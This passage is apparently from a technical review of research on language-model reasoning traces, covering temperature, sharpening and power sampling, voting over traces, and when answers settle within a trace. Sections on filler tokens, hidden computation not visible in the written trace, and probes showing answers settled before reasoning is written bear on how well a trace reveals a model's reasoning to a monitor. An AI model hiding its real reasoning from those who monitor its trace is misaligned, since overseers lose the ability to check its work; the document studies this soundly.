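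Greedy decoding does not always make reasoning traces loop. Pan and colleagues counted replies that failed to generate properly as failed recall, so failed recall should have risen at T = 0 if many traces had looped. It fell slightly for three of their four models and rose by 0.9 points for the fourth. Their limit was 32,768 tokens, and recalling a date may not require a long trace. When Grok reasoned, it also solved about as many problems at T = 0 as at higher temperatures. Looping seems to depend on both the model and the task, so it is safer to count unfinished traces than to assume that temperature zero is harmful.

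### Limits on temperature and the missing experiment

The restrictions described earlier make it hard to vary the temperature on some proprietary reasoning models. Gerstmayr and colleagues ran the two proprietary models in their study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, only at default settings.

Settings with similar names also differ between companies. The services in Madur's study offer a token budget (Anthropic), effort levels (OpenAI), thinking levels (Google) and an on-off switch (Together AI), and he notes that the computation behind these settings is not fully comparable.

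Even when a service accepts a temperature setting, evaluators should check that it has an effect. Salah and Muneer used Grok-4.1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. They drew one answer per combination, and accuracy with reasoning barely changed across temperatures. The results would look much the same if the setting had never reached the hidden trace. They could have tested this by drawing several replies per problem at T = 0 and at T = 1 and comparing how much the replies varied.

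Renze and Guven tested GPT-3.5 on judgement tasks with and without reasoning at each temperature, and Li and colleagues did the same with judge models, but these models wrote only brief reasoning when prompted. Repeating these tests on an open-weight model like Qwen3-32B, which can answer with thinking on or off, would show whether the results hold for long reasoning traces.

The direct-answer half of that experiment would take very little compute. When a direct answer is a single token, its probabilities at T = 1 determine its probabilities at every other temperature, by the formula that defines temperature. One pass over the questions therefore gives D(T) for all temperatures, with no sampling noise from the answers. Only the reasoning traces have to be generated again at each temperature. With 1,000 questions and one trace per question at each of two temperatures, the standard error of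 the change in accuracy would be about 1 point if the model answered 10% of the questions correctly at only one of the two temperatures. The comparable error in the Grok experiment was almost nine times as large.

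## Is reasoning only a sharper choice among answers the model already had?

Changing the temperature tests only one kind of sharpening, which acts on each token separately. A broader claim is that training a model to reason, and perhaps reasoning itself, only moves probability towards outputs the model already favoured. If so, a trained model would produce good answers more often, but only answers it could already have reached before training.

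Much of the evidence for this claim comes from pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* cites studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than their starting models on a single attempt but lower when k was large. The trained models' attempts seem to have become too similar. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers to each of 100 mathematics problems. The rate of duplicate answers was 83% for a model trained by reinforcement learning and 58% for its starting model sampled at a low temperature.

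On judgement tasks, pass@k is much less informative. Random guessing gets a two-option question right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, so a high pass@10 on such questions does not show that the model could already reach the answer by reasoning.

### Sharpening answers and sharpening whole outputs

Sharpening with strength α raises each probability to the power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 1/α does the same for a single token. At α = 4, a 60–40 preference becomes about 84–16. The effect on accuracy depends on which probabilities are sharpened.

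| What is sharpened | Weight before rescaling |
| --- | --- |
| The direct answer | p(a \| x)^α |
| The whole output, trace and answer together | [p(r \| x) · p(a \| x, r)]^α |
| The reasoned answer, added up over all traces | P(a \| x)^α |

Ji and colleagues give a toy example in which a model has to add 2 and 2. With 40% probability it starts by planning, then calculates and answers 4 in 95% of cases. With 60% probability it guesses, and answers 4 in 55% of cases. In either case, its only other answer is 5.

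| | Starts with a plan | Answers 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original probabilities | 40.0% | 71.0% |
| Temperature 0.25 at each step | 16.5% | 74.2% |
| Whole outputs raised to the power 4 | 54.8% | 86.0% |
| Reasoned answers raised to the power 4 | – | 97.3% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model guess even more often, because guessing is the more probable opening. But the guesses are split between 4 (33%) and 5 (27%), so the most probable complete output is the plan that ends in 4 (38%). Raising the probability of each complete output to the power 4 therefore favours the plan. Sharpening the reasoned answer means first adding the probabilities of the two routes to 4, which total 71%, and then applying the power.

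Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that methods should sharpen the reasoned answer rather than the whole output. Sharpening whole outputs makes two traces compete even when they reach the same answer by different routes.

### Voting over many traces

As α grows, sharpening the reasoned answer puts all the probability on the answer that the model's traces reach most often. An evaluator can estimate that answer by taking a vote among sampled traces. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 traces per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and took the most common final answer.

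One of their questions is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. PaLM's greedy trace contained only an unsupported claim that it is and ended with the answer yes. Two sampled traces mentioned Albany, New York, and ended with the correct answer, no. One of them included a comparison of the two populations, with slightly wrong figures.

Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The same paper also tested the judgement tasks in this table. In all of them except BoolQ, the model has to decide whether one statement follows from another.

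| PaLM | Direct answer | One greedy trace | Vote over 40 traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.8% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| e-SNLI | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| BoolQ | 71.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

On e-SNLI and RTE, a single trace scored about 5 points lower than a direct answer, but the vote scored 2 to 3 points higher than a direct answer. Scoring only one trace can therefore make reasoning look harmful on a task where most traces lead to the right answer. The vote takes 40 times as much compute as one trace, though Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 traces give most of the benefit.

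Voting works best when wrong answers are spread over many options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a correct answer with only 30% of the traces can win if the rest are split among many wrong answers. This is common in arithmetic but impossible on a two-option question. Ji and colleagues' results with 16 traces per question fit this explanation. Voting raised the accuracy of all three of their starting models on MATH-500, by 10 to 29 points. On the four-option science questions of GPQA, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 27.8% to 38.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 27.8% to 28.2%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B stayed at 33.3%.

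### One trace against many direct answers

Producing a reasoning trace takes far more computation than answering directly, so a fair test should give direct answering the same amount. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) makes this argument about methods in which a model criticises and rewrites its own work. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, so the right comparison is a vote over seven independent attempts.

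For a judgement task, the equivalent test compares one reasoned answer with a vote over many direct answers. A 1,000-token reasoning trace takes about as much generation as 1,000 one-token answers. But extra votes help only on questions where the model already favours the right option. This table gives the chance that a vote picks the right option out of two.

| Direct answers in the vote | Right option holds 60% | Wrong option holds 60% |
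| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When the model gives the wrong option a 60% probability, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. With 1,000 votes, the majority is almost always the more probable option, which greedy decoding finds with a single token. So when the direct answer is one token long, comparing the reasoned answer with the greedy direct answer can stand in for the equal-compute comparison and takes very little extra compute.

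Qwen3-32B's result on StrategyQA already serves as this test. With thinking, the model scored 10 points higher than it did answering directly at temperature zero. A vote over a thousand direct answers to the same prompts would have scored about the same as the temperature-zero answers, so it could not have matched the score with thinking.

A vote can do better if the prompt changes between answers, for example by reordering the options, because that changes the probabilities. It is unclear how much this would help with direct answers. Wang and colleagues put the worked examples in the prompt in 40 different orders and had LaMDA write a greedy trace for each. Voting over these traces raised its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 55.1% to 57.0%, while voting over 40 traces sampled from one prompt raised it to 59.8%.

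### The written steps in "NoThinking"

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, seem to report the opposite result, that generating many answers without thinking can match or beat answering with thinking. They introduced NoThinking, a method that inserts a reasoning section reading "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the tasks were mathematics, programming and formal proofs.

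On most benchmarks, NoThinking was less accurate than thinking on a single attempt but caught up with it in pass@k at the largest k, using 2 to 5 times fewer tokens. It often did better when both modes had the same token limit. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9%. Ma and colleagues enforced the limit by stopping the trace and making the model answer immediately, so this result mostly shows that a short complete solution is more likely to be right than the start of a long one.

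The results for majority votes are mixed. At 3,500 tokens, NoThinking led by 3.3 points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, a difference of one question out of 30 each time. The two modes tied on AMC 2023 at 2,400 tokens. On OlympiadBench, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, thinking led 59.1% to 55.5%.

Ma and colleagues also compared a vote over NoThinking replies, weighted by the model's confidence, with a single trace of unlimited length. The vote scored 55.8% on OlympiadBench and the trace 54.1%. The vote reduced waiting time ninefold, measured by the longest reply, but it could still have used more tokens in total, so this was not a comparison at equal compute.

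The other difference is that the NoThinking replies contain reasoning. On a problem that gives two equations with logarithms and asks for the product of x and y, the model wrote 6,099 tokens with thinking on and 373 with NoThinking. The NoThinking prompt told it to answer "directly without any thinking process", but it began by stating a rule for logarithms and applying it to the first equation. The votes are therefore over short worked solutions, and they can't show what a vote over answers without reasoning would achieve.

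Tan and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, which is closer to a judgement task. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same series fell from 47.5% to 19.2% with NoThinking, although it still wrote 688 tokens per question. Guessing would score 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no readable answer. The 32-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues used scored 62.1% with thinking and 62.6% with NoThinking, but it hardly stopped reasoning in the second mode, writing 6,576 tokens compared with 6,690 in the first.

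### Sampling whole outputs from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du asked whether sharpening a model's distribution over whole outputs could replace reinforcement learning. They aim to sample from the power distribution, which gives each complete output x a probability proportional to p(x)^α. Computing these probabilities exactly requires a sum over every possible output, so they approximate the sampling by repeatedly rewriting outputs.

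The program writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after that position, and replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}.

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Including it corrects for the program proposing some texts more often than others. After ten such attempts, the program moves on to the next block. No step uses a correct answer or a reward. The method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

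Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared the results with those from the same starting models after training on mathematics problems with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| | Starting model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **MATH-500** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
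| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| **GPQA** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models on MATH-500, power sampling gave about 86% of the improvement that GRPO gave. Lowering the temperature alone gave 54% and 67%. This is good evidence that much of GRPO's improvement to these models in mathematics came from choosing better among solutions they could already write. Phi-3.5-mini is a weaker test, because GRPO barely improved it even on mathematics.

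The GPQA results are harder to interpret because the test has only 198 questions, and power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by 7, 3 and 14 questions for the three models. Ji and colleagues used a faster approximation of power sampling that looks ahead from each candidate continuation, and their GPQA results were also mixed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the approximation scored 40.9%, slightly more than GRPO. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, it scored 36.4%, while low-temperature sampling scored 43.0% and GRPO scored 33.3%, the same as the starting model.

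### Does the power distribution itself help?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that these methods sample from the power distribution. At α = 4, Karan and Du's rewriting method accepted almost any change that made the text more probable and rejected most others, so it moved towards probable text and then stayed there. They also examined Power-SMC, a faster related method that grows many outputs in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. Its 64 parallel outputs were soon equivalent to only about 8 independent ones.

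A simpler method did about as well on many of the tests. It draws several complete outputs at a low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. To test the power distribution by itself, Talwar and colleagues also trained models to imitate it directly, using the starting model's own probabilities as the reward.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA |
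| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 73.1% | 35.9% | 38.9% | 29.1% |
| Low temperature | 75.4% | 35.1% | 41.7% | 29.4% |
| Power-SMC | 76.9% | 35.8% | 46.6% | 28.0% |
| Most probable of several | 77.0% | 36.5% | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| Trained to imitate the power distribution | 78.4% | 41.0% | 43.6% | 29.2% |

They conclude that faithfully targeting the power distribution improves on using a low temperature only when the starting model already suits the task. The results fit this conclusion, but they come from two models, and the weaker one still gained 1.9 points on MATH-500. A third model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed into very short outputs during this training.

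The collapse happens because every extra token multiplies an output's probability by a number below one, so short outputs tend to be more probable than long ones. Suppose a model gives a bare answer 1% of the time, and otherwise writes one of 9,900 traces, each with a probability of 0.01%. If we raise each whole output's probability to the power 4 and renormalise, the bare answer has 99.99% of the probability. Sharpening whole outputs can therefore remove reasoning as well as improve it.

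Sharpening can also make a vote less accurate. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026), switching to power sampling at α = 4 lowered the score of a vote over eight outputs in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three traces reach the right answer with 15% probability each, one trace reaches a wrong answer with 25%, and the rest is scattered. The right answer leads by 45% to 25%. At α = 4, the wrong answer has about 72% of the four traces' combined probability. The sharpened outputs lose the variety that the vote relies on, much as a judge's scores can lose useful spread after a short explanation.

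The 2022 self-consistency experiments contain an early sign of this. PaLM scored 74.4% on GSM8K with unweighted votes, but 59.9% when Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of the whole output, which is roughly like sharpening with α = 2. Correcting the weights for length made them nearly equal and brought the score back to 74.1%.

### What sharpening can explain about a gain over direct answers

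The outputs in the power-sampling experiments contain written reasoning. On MATH-500, Karan and Du's power-sampled outputs averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the starting model and 671 after GRPO. The experiments therefore compare better-chosen reasoning with ordinary reasoning, and none of them includes a condition in which the model answers directly.

Suppose that in the 2 + 2 example a guess is now 4 in only 45% of cases and 5 in the other 55%. A greedy direct answer is then 5, and so is the majority answer among many guesses. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 reduces the overall probability of answering 4 from 65% to 42%, because the model guesses more often. Raising the probabilities of whole outputs to the power 4 instead increases it from 65% to 69%, because the most probable complete output is still the plan that ends in 4.

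In this example, the model already had the right solution, since it wrote that solution 38% of the time before any sharpening. But the model favoured 5 when it answered directly, and the calculation leads it to 4. Sharpening only makes the model more likely to write the calculation. A single gain can therefore come from both sharpening whole outputs and an inference step.

Sharpening the direct answer can't explain a gain over greedy direct answers, such as the 10 points on StrategyQA. Sharpening whole outputs could plausibly explain much of reinforcement learning's improvement in mathematics, though the evidence from GPQA is thin. Sharpening whole outputs explains why a trained model writes good reasoning traces more often, but not why a good trace leads to a better answer than no trace.

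## When in the trace the answer is settled

If a trace improves on the greedy direct answer, as it did for Qwen3-32B on StrategyQA, the answer must have changed at some point before the end of the trace. To find out where, researchers can cut the trace short and make the model answer, alter one of the steps, replace the trace with meaningless text, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the coming answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

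Let aᵢ be the answer that a model gives when an evaluator stops its trace after i of n sentences. Then a₀ is a forced direct answer and aₙ is the final answer. The commitment point c is the earliest point after which the answer no longer changes, so that

aᵢ = aₙ for every i ≥ c.

Suppose that two traces have 100 sentences each, with commitment points c = 0 and c = 20. Stopping both after 20 sentences would save 80% of the text without changing either answer. But in the second trace, the first 20 sentences changed the answer. Only c = 0 suggests that the model wrote its reasoning after the answer was settled, and even then the model may have been checking an answer that happened to be right.

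Over many questions, the reasoning gain relative to forced answers is

P(a₀ wrong, aₙ right) − P(a₀ right, aₙ wrong).

Traces with c = 0 add nothing to either term, so the whole gain comes from traces in which the answer changed. A long stretch of reasoning after the change does not reduce that gain.

### Cutting and altering traces

These tests largely go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, at a temperature of 0.8. The traces averaged only four sentences. In one test, the researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from the shortened trace, as Kou and colleagues later did with questions about "some". In another, they had a model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let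 the original model continue from there.

In one algebra question, 30% of an invented people own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the altered trace had 20% instead of 24%, the model reached 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

The last two columns of this table show how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

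| | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

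On AQuA, the full trace led to a different answer from the direct one more than 60% of the time. On the school science tasks, it did so less than 10% of the time, so c was probably zero for most of those questions. The low rate on ARC Easy was almost guaranteed, because two sets of answers that are both 96% correct can differ on at most 8% of questions. The OpenBookQA result is more informative, because sets of answers that are 82% and 84% correct could differ on up to 34%.

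On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one point, because the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong nearly cancelled out. A step that affects the answer can therefore still be a bad step.

In every task, inserting a mistake in the trace changed the answer more often than cutting the trace did. Some of this may be sampling noise, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake. But it also makes sense that a model would follow a wrong statement in its trace even on a question it could have answered without the trace, so altering a step can show that the model uses the text even when cutting the trace shows that it doesn't need it.

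### Filler text and hidden steps

Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task. This result and a similar one from Wei and colleagues suggested that a trace helps because of its content, not the extra computation.

That conclusion no longer holds for all models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. In one of their tasks, the model learns that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and has to give 3da − 79, which is 164. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models by having them count to 100 before answering. These are some of the results from both papers:

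| | Task | No filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | Equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 | Equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding two recalled facts | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% |

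Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, the largest gain in the 13-model comparison. But the model's interface does not let researchers write the filler into its replies, so the replies they could use may not be representative.

Brauer and colleagues also found evidence that the models calculate during the filler. The researchers could read intermediate values, such as 81 for da, from the activations at the filler positions. When they replaced the stored activations at those positions with ones from another question, DeepSeek V3's answer to the equations changed 35% of the time, and 6% of the time it became the other question's answer.

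With filler, the intermediate values were spread over the filler positions in much the same order as they appear across the model's layers when it answers directly, whereas in a written trace each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. Filler seems to give the model more room for the same calculation it would have done without it, while a written trace lets it work through the steps one at a time.

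Baherwani and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. In one test, Qwen3-235B still benefited from filler when they blocked the filler positions from receiving information about the question, so the benefit could not have come from working on the question there. They also sampled at temperature 1, so some of their gains could be sharpening, which a greedy run would have revealed. They describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from a written trace on the same problems. All of these tasks involve calculation or recall with a free answer, so it is unclear whether filler would help a model choose between two options.

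Newer models can also answer some multi-step questions without a trace. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested questions like which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. According to Brauer and colleagues, Gemini got the 34% with 300 tokens of counting as filler, and scored 18% without it.

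Such successes could come from memory if the model has seen the two facts together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) controlled for this by training models on invented facts. It reports that, without a trace, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Models can therefore sometimes answer a two-step question by inference, rather than simple recall, without a written trace.

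### Easy recall and hard science in "Reasoning Theater"

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early the final answer can be predicted in the traces of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, and from GPQA Diamond, which has harder science questions.

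They predicted the answer in three ways at each point in a trace. They used a probe to estimate the probability of each option. They also forced an answer by closing the reasoning section and reading the model's probabilities for the four letters. The third method used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the trace so far, either by the option the model was heading toward or as not showing one.

The probe has to combine activations from many positions. A simpler probe that used only the current token predicted R1's final MMLU answer 32% of the time, close to chance. The full probe predicted it 88% of the time, averaged over the whole trace.

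On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while Gemini became as accurate only later. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step, and its prediction never changed, even though R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

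The gap between the probe and Gemini measures what can be learned from the text, which matters to someone monitoring a model through its trace. The gap also depends on how readily Gemini makes a prediction, and it was instructed not to guess early. Whether the trace affects the answer depends on how often the probe's first prediction matches the final answer. The best measure of this is the share of traces in which the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below that level, which was 215 of 522 (41%) for R1 on MMLU and 124 of 514 (24%) for GPT-OSS. In these traces, the answer was very probably settled before the first step.

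In some of the other traces, R1's answer really does change. One question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1's early reasoning supported the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning identified the difference between the versions and R1 changed its answer. The probe's prediction then changed too. Even a prediction of 90% partway through a trace does not always mean that the answer is settled.

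On GPQA, predictions of R1's final answer started out much less accurate and improved gradually as R1 reasoned. At the start of the trace, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the final answer on about 60% of questions, compared with 44% for two independent guesses, so R1 had some early leaning but most of the evidence came later. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, which may make the answers to GPQA questions look less settled than they were, but the forced answers, which don't have this problem, showed the same pattern.

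Difficulty also depends on the model. In the smallest model trained to imitate R1 (1.5 billion parameters), the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A smaller model may have to reason through a question that R1 can answer from memory.

Boppana and colleagues then stopped traces as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the threshold. For R1, thresholds that kept 97% of the original accuracy saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA.

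A shorter trace that keeps 97% of a model's accuracy can still lose most of the gain from reasoning. Suppose a model scores 86% answering directly and 90% with a full trace. Keeping 97% of that 90% gives a score of 87.3%, which loses 2.7 of the 4 points that reasoning added. So even if traces can be much shorter on easy questions, the full trace may still have helped the model answer a few other questions correctly.

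Each model ran at only one temperature, 0.6 for R1 and 1 for GPT-OSS, so the study can't show whether changing the temperature makes answers settle earlier or later.

### Locating the commitment point

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. The traces came from sampling at a temperature of 0.7. After each sentence, they closed the reasoning section, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the answer and the model's confidence, pᵢ. They placed the commitment point at the sentence with the largest increase,

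Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest increase in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma's answer was often settled after only 13–23% of its tokens, so up to 87% of the text came afterwards. For gpt-oss-20b, the answer settled after 43–68% of the tokens.

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces for questions the model could not answer correctly without reasoning, and only if the full trace raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 points. The study therefore cannot find cases where the answer was right from the start, but it gives good evidence that the steps before the commitment point matter when reasoning helps.

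The filter may also explain why Scalena and colleagues found that the commitment point depended more on the model than on task difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty. Much of the difference between MMLU and GPQA comes from questions that the model can answer at once, and the filter removed those.

In many traces, the model was confident in at least one wrong answer before reaching the final one. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, traces with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. Independent traces of the same problem tended to contain the same wrong guesses. This looks like real uncertainty between a few candidates, although a longer trace also has more places where a wrong guess could appear.

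To test both sides of the commitment point, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems by up to 5.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the point | Same answer, changes after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changes before the commitment point did much more damage than changes after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the traces with early changes ended at the commitment point, while with changes in the tail the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to its answer. Even so, changing half of the numbers in the tail altered 28% of the answers. So the model did not need the tail to reach its answer, but a corrupted tail could overturn an answer that had already settled.

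They then trained probes on MATH-500 to recognise the commitment point while the model was still writing. The abstract reports traces up to 55% shorter with negligible loss. That figure is the median reduction for Gemma on MATH-500 and for Qwen3-14B on its best benchmark other than MATH-500. The probe stopped 16% of Gemma's MATH-500 traces too early. For gpt-oss-20b, the median reduction on MATH-500 was 35%.

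The published accuracies for gpt-oss-20b show a larger loss than "negligible" suggests. On MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, a loss of about 9 points. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of tokens. It is much easier to tell that an answer has settled when the whole trace is available than while the model is still writing it.

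### A step-by-step comparison of nine models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks under greedy decoding. At each step, they translated the model's activations into word probabilities and treated the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were steps where the internal signal barely changed while the model continued to write.

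The agreement rate is hard to interpret. It tracks the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model ends up giving. A trace can also mention the correct option while going through the choices, long before choosing it. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but only 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Models this closely related are unlikely to reason so differently, so the measure probably also reflects something else, such as how each model formats its answer.

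Li, Yang and colleagues come closer to testing what the trace does in their cutting experiment. They took 2,088 traces where the only kind of mismatch was that the model kept writing after it seemed to commit to an answer, cut each trace at a step where this happened, and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. They take this as evidence that the text after commitment was empty.

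However, they chose the step where the correct answer had its highest internal probability. Cutting there should give more correct answers than cutting elsewhere, even if every step was useful. A random cut will also often fall before the answer has settled. The experiment shows that the internal signal predicts the model's answer, but showing that the rest of the text added nothing would require a comparison with the full trace.

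Cutting the trace at the chosen step raised accuracy over a nearby cut by 8.0 points on logical deduction, 7.7 on tracking shuffled objects and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro. It made almost no difference on MATH-500 and GPQA. The researchers suggest that on the harder benchmarks the model was still working out the answer at steps where it looked settled.

They also replaced one apparently settled step with text from a different trace and kept the rest. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is consistent with no effect. Replacing one of the other steps in the same trace lowered it by about 2 points. This is better evidence that the models made little use of the settled steps, though a loss of 2 points means most of the other steps were not individually essential either.

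The paper also reports that reasoning helped most where the agreement rate was lowest, with a correlation of −0.42. The result depends on one benchmark, ProsQA, where models find a path through a network of invented categories, and without it the correlation is +0.09. Accuracy on ProsQA was near zero without a trace and above 94% with one. But its questions name two candidate answers, so guessing should score about 50%. The near-zero score probably means that many direct answers were unreadable, as with StrategyQA in the 2022 experiments by Kojima and colleagues.

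A small check at a temperature of 0.6 covered two combinations of model and benchmark, with 60 questions and three samples each.

| | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, T = 0.6 | All three samples agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 60.0% | 75% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, ProsQA | 95.0% | 97.2% | 93% |

With 60 questions, either change in accuracy could be noise. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the early commitment they found is not an artefact of greedy decoding. But at a temperature of 0.6 they measured only accuracy, length and consistency, not when the answer settled. Samples could agree on the final answer but settle on it at very different points in the trace.

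### Changes of mind at different temperatures

Reasoning traces often contain a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", followed by a new approach. If these changes of approach corrected errors, they would be clear examples of useful inference steps. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched for them in more than a million traces in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, using GPT-4o to detect real changes of strategy. Most of the traces came from small models that the researchers had trained, sampled at temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7.

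| All temperatures combined | Traces with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |

In mathematics, traces with a change of mind were less accurate at all four temperatures. For the smallest model, the difference was 18.4 points over all temperatures and 11.8 points at T = 0.7. When the researchers compared traces of the same problem, the differences shrank to about 8 and 6 points. More than half of the 18.4-point difference therefore seems to arise because changes of mind are more common on hard problems.

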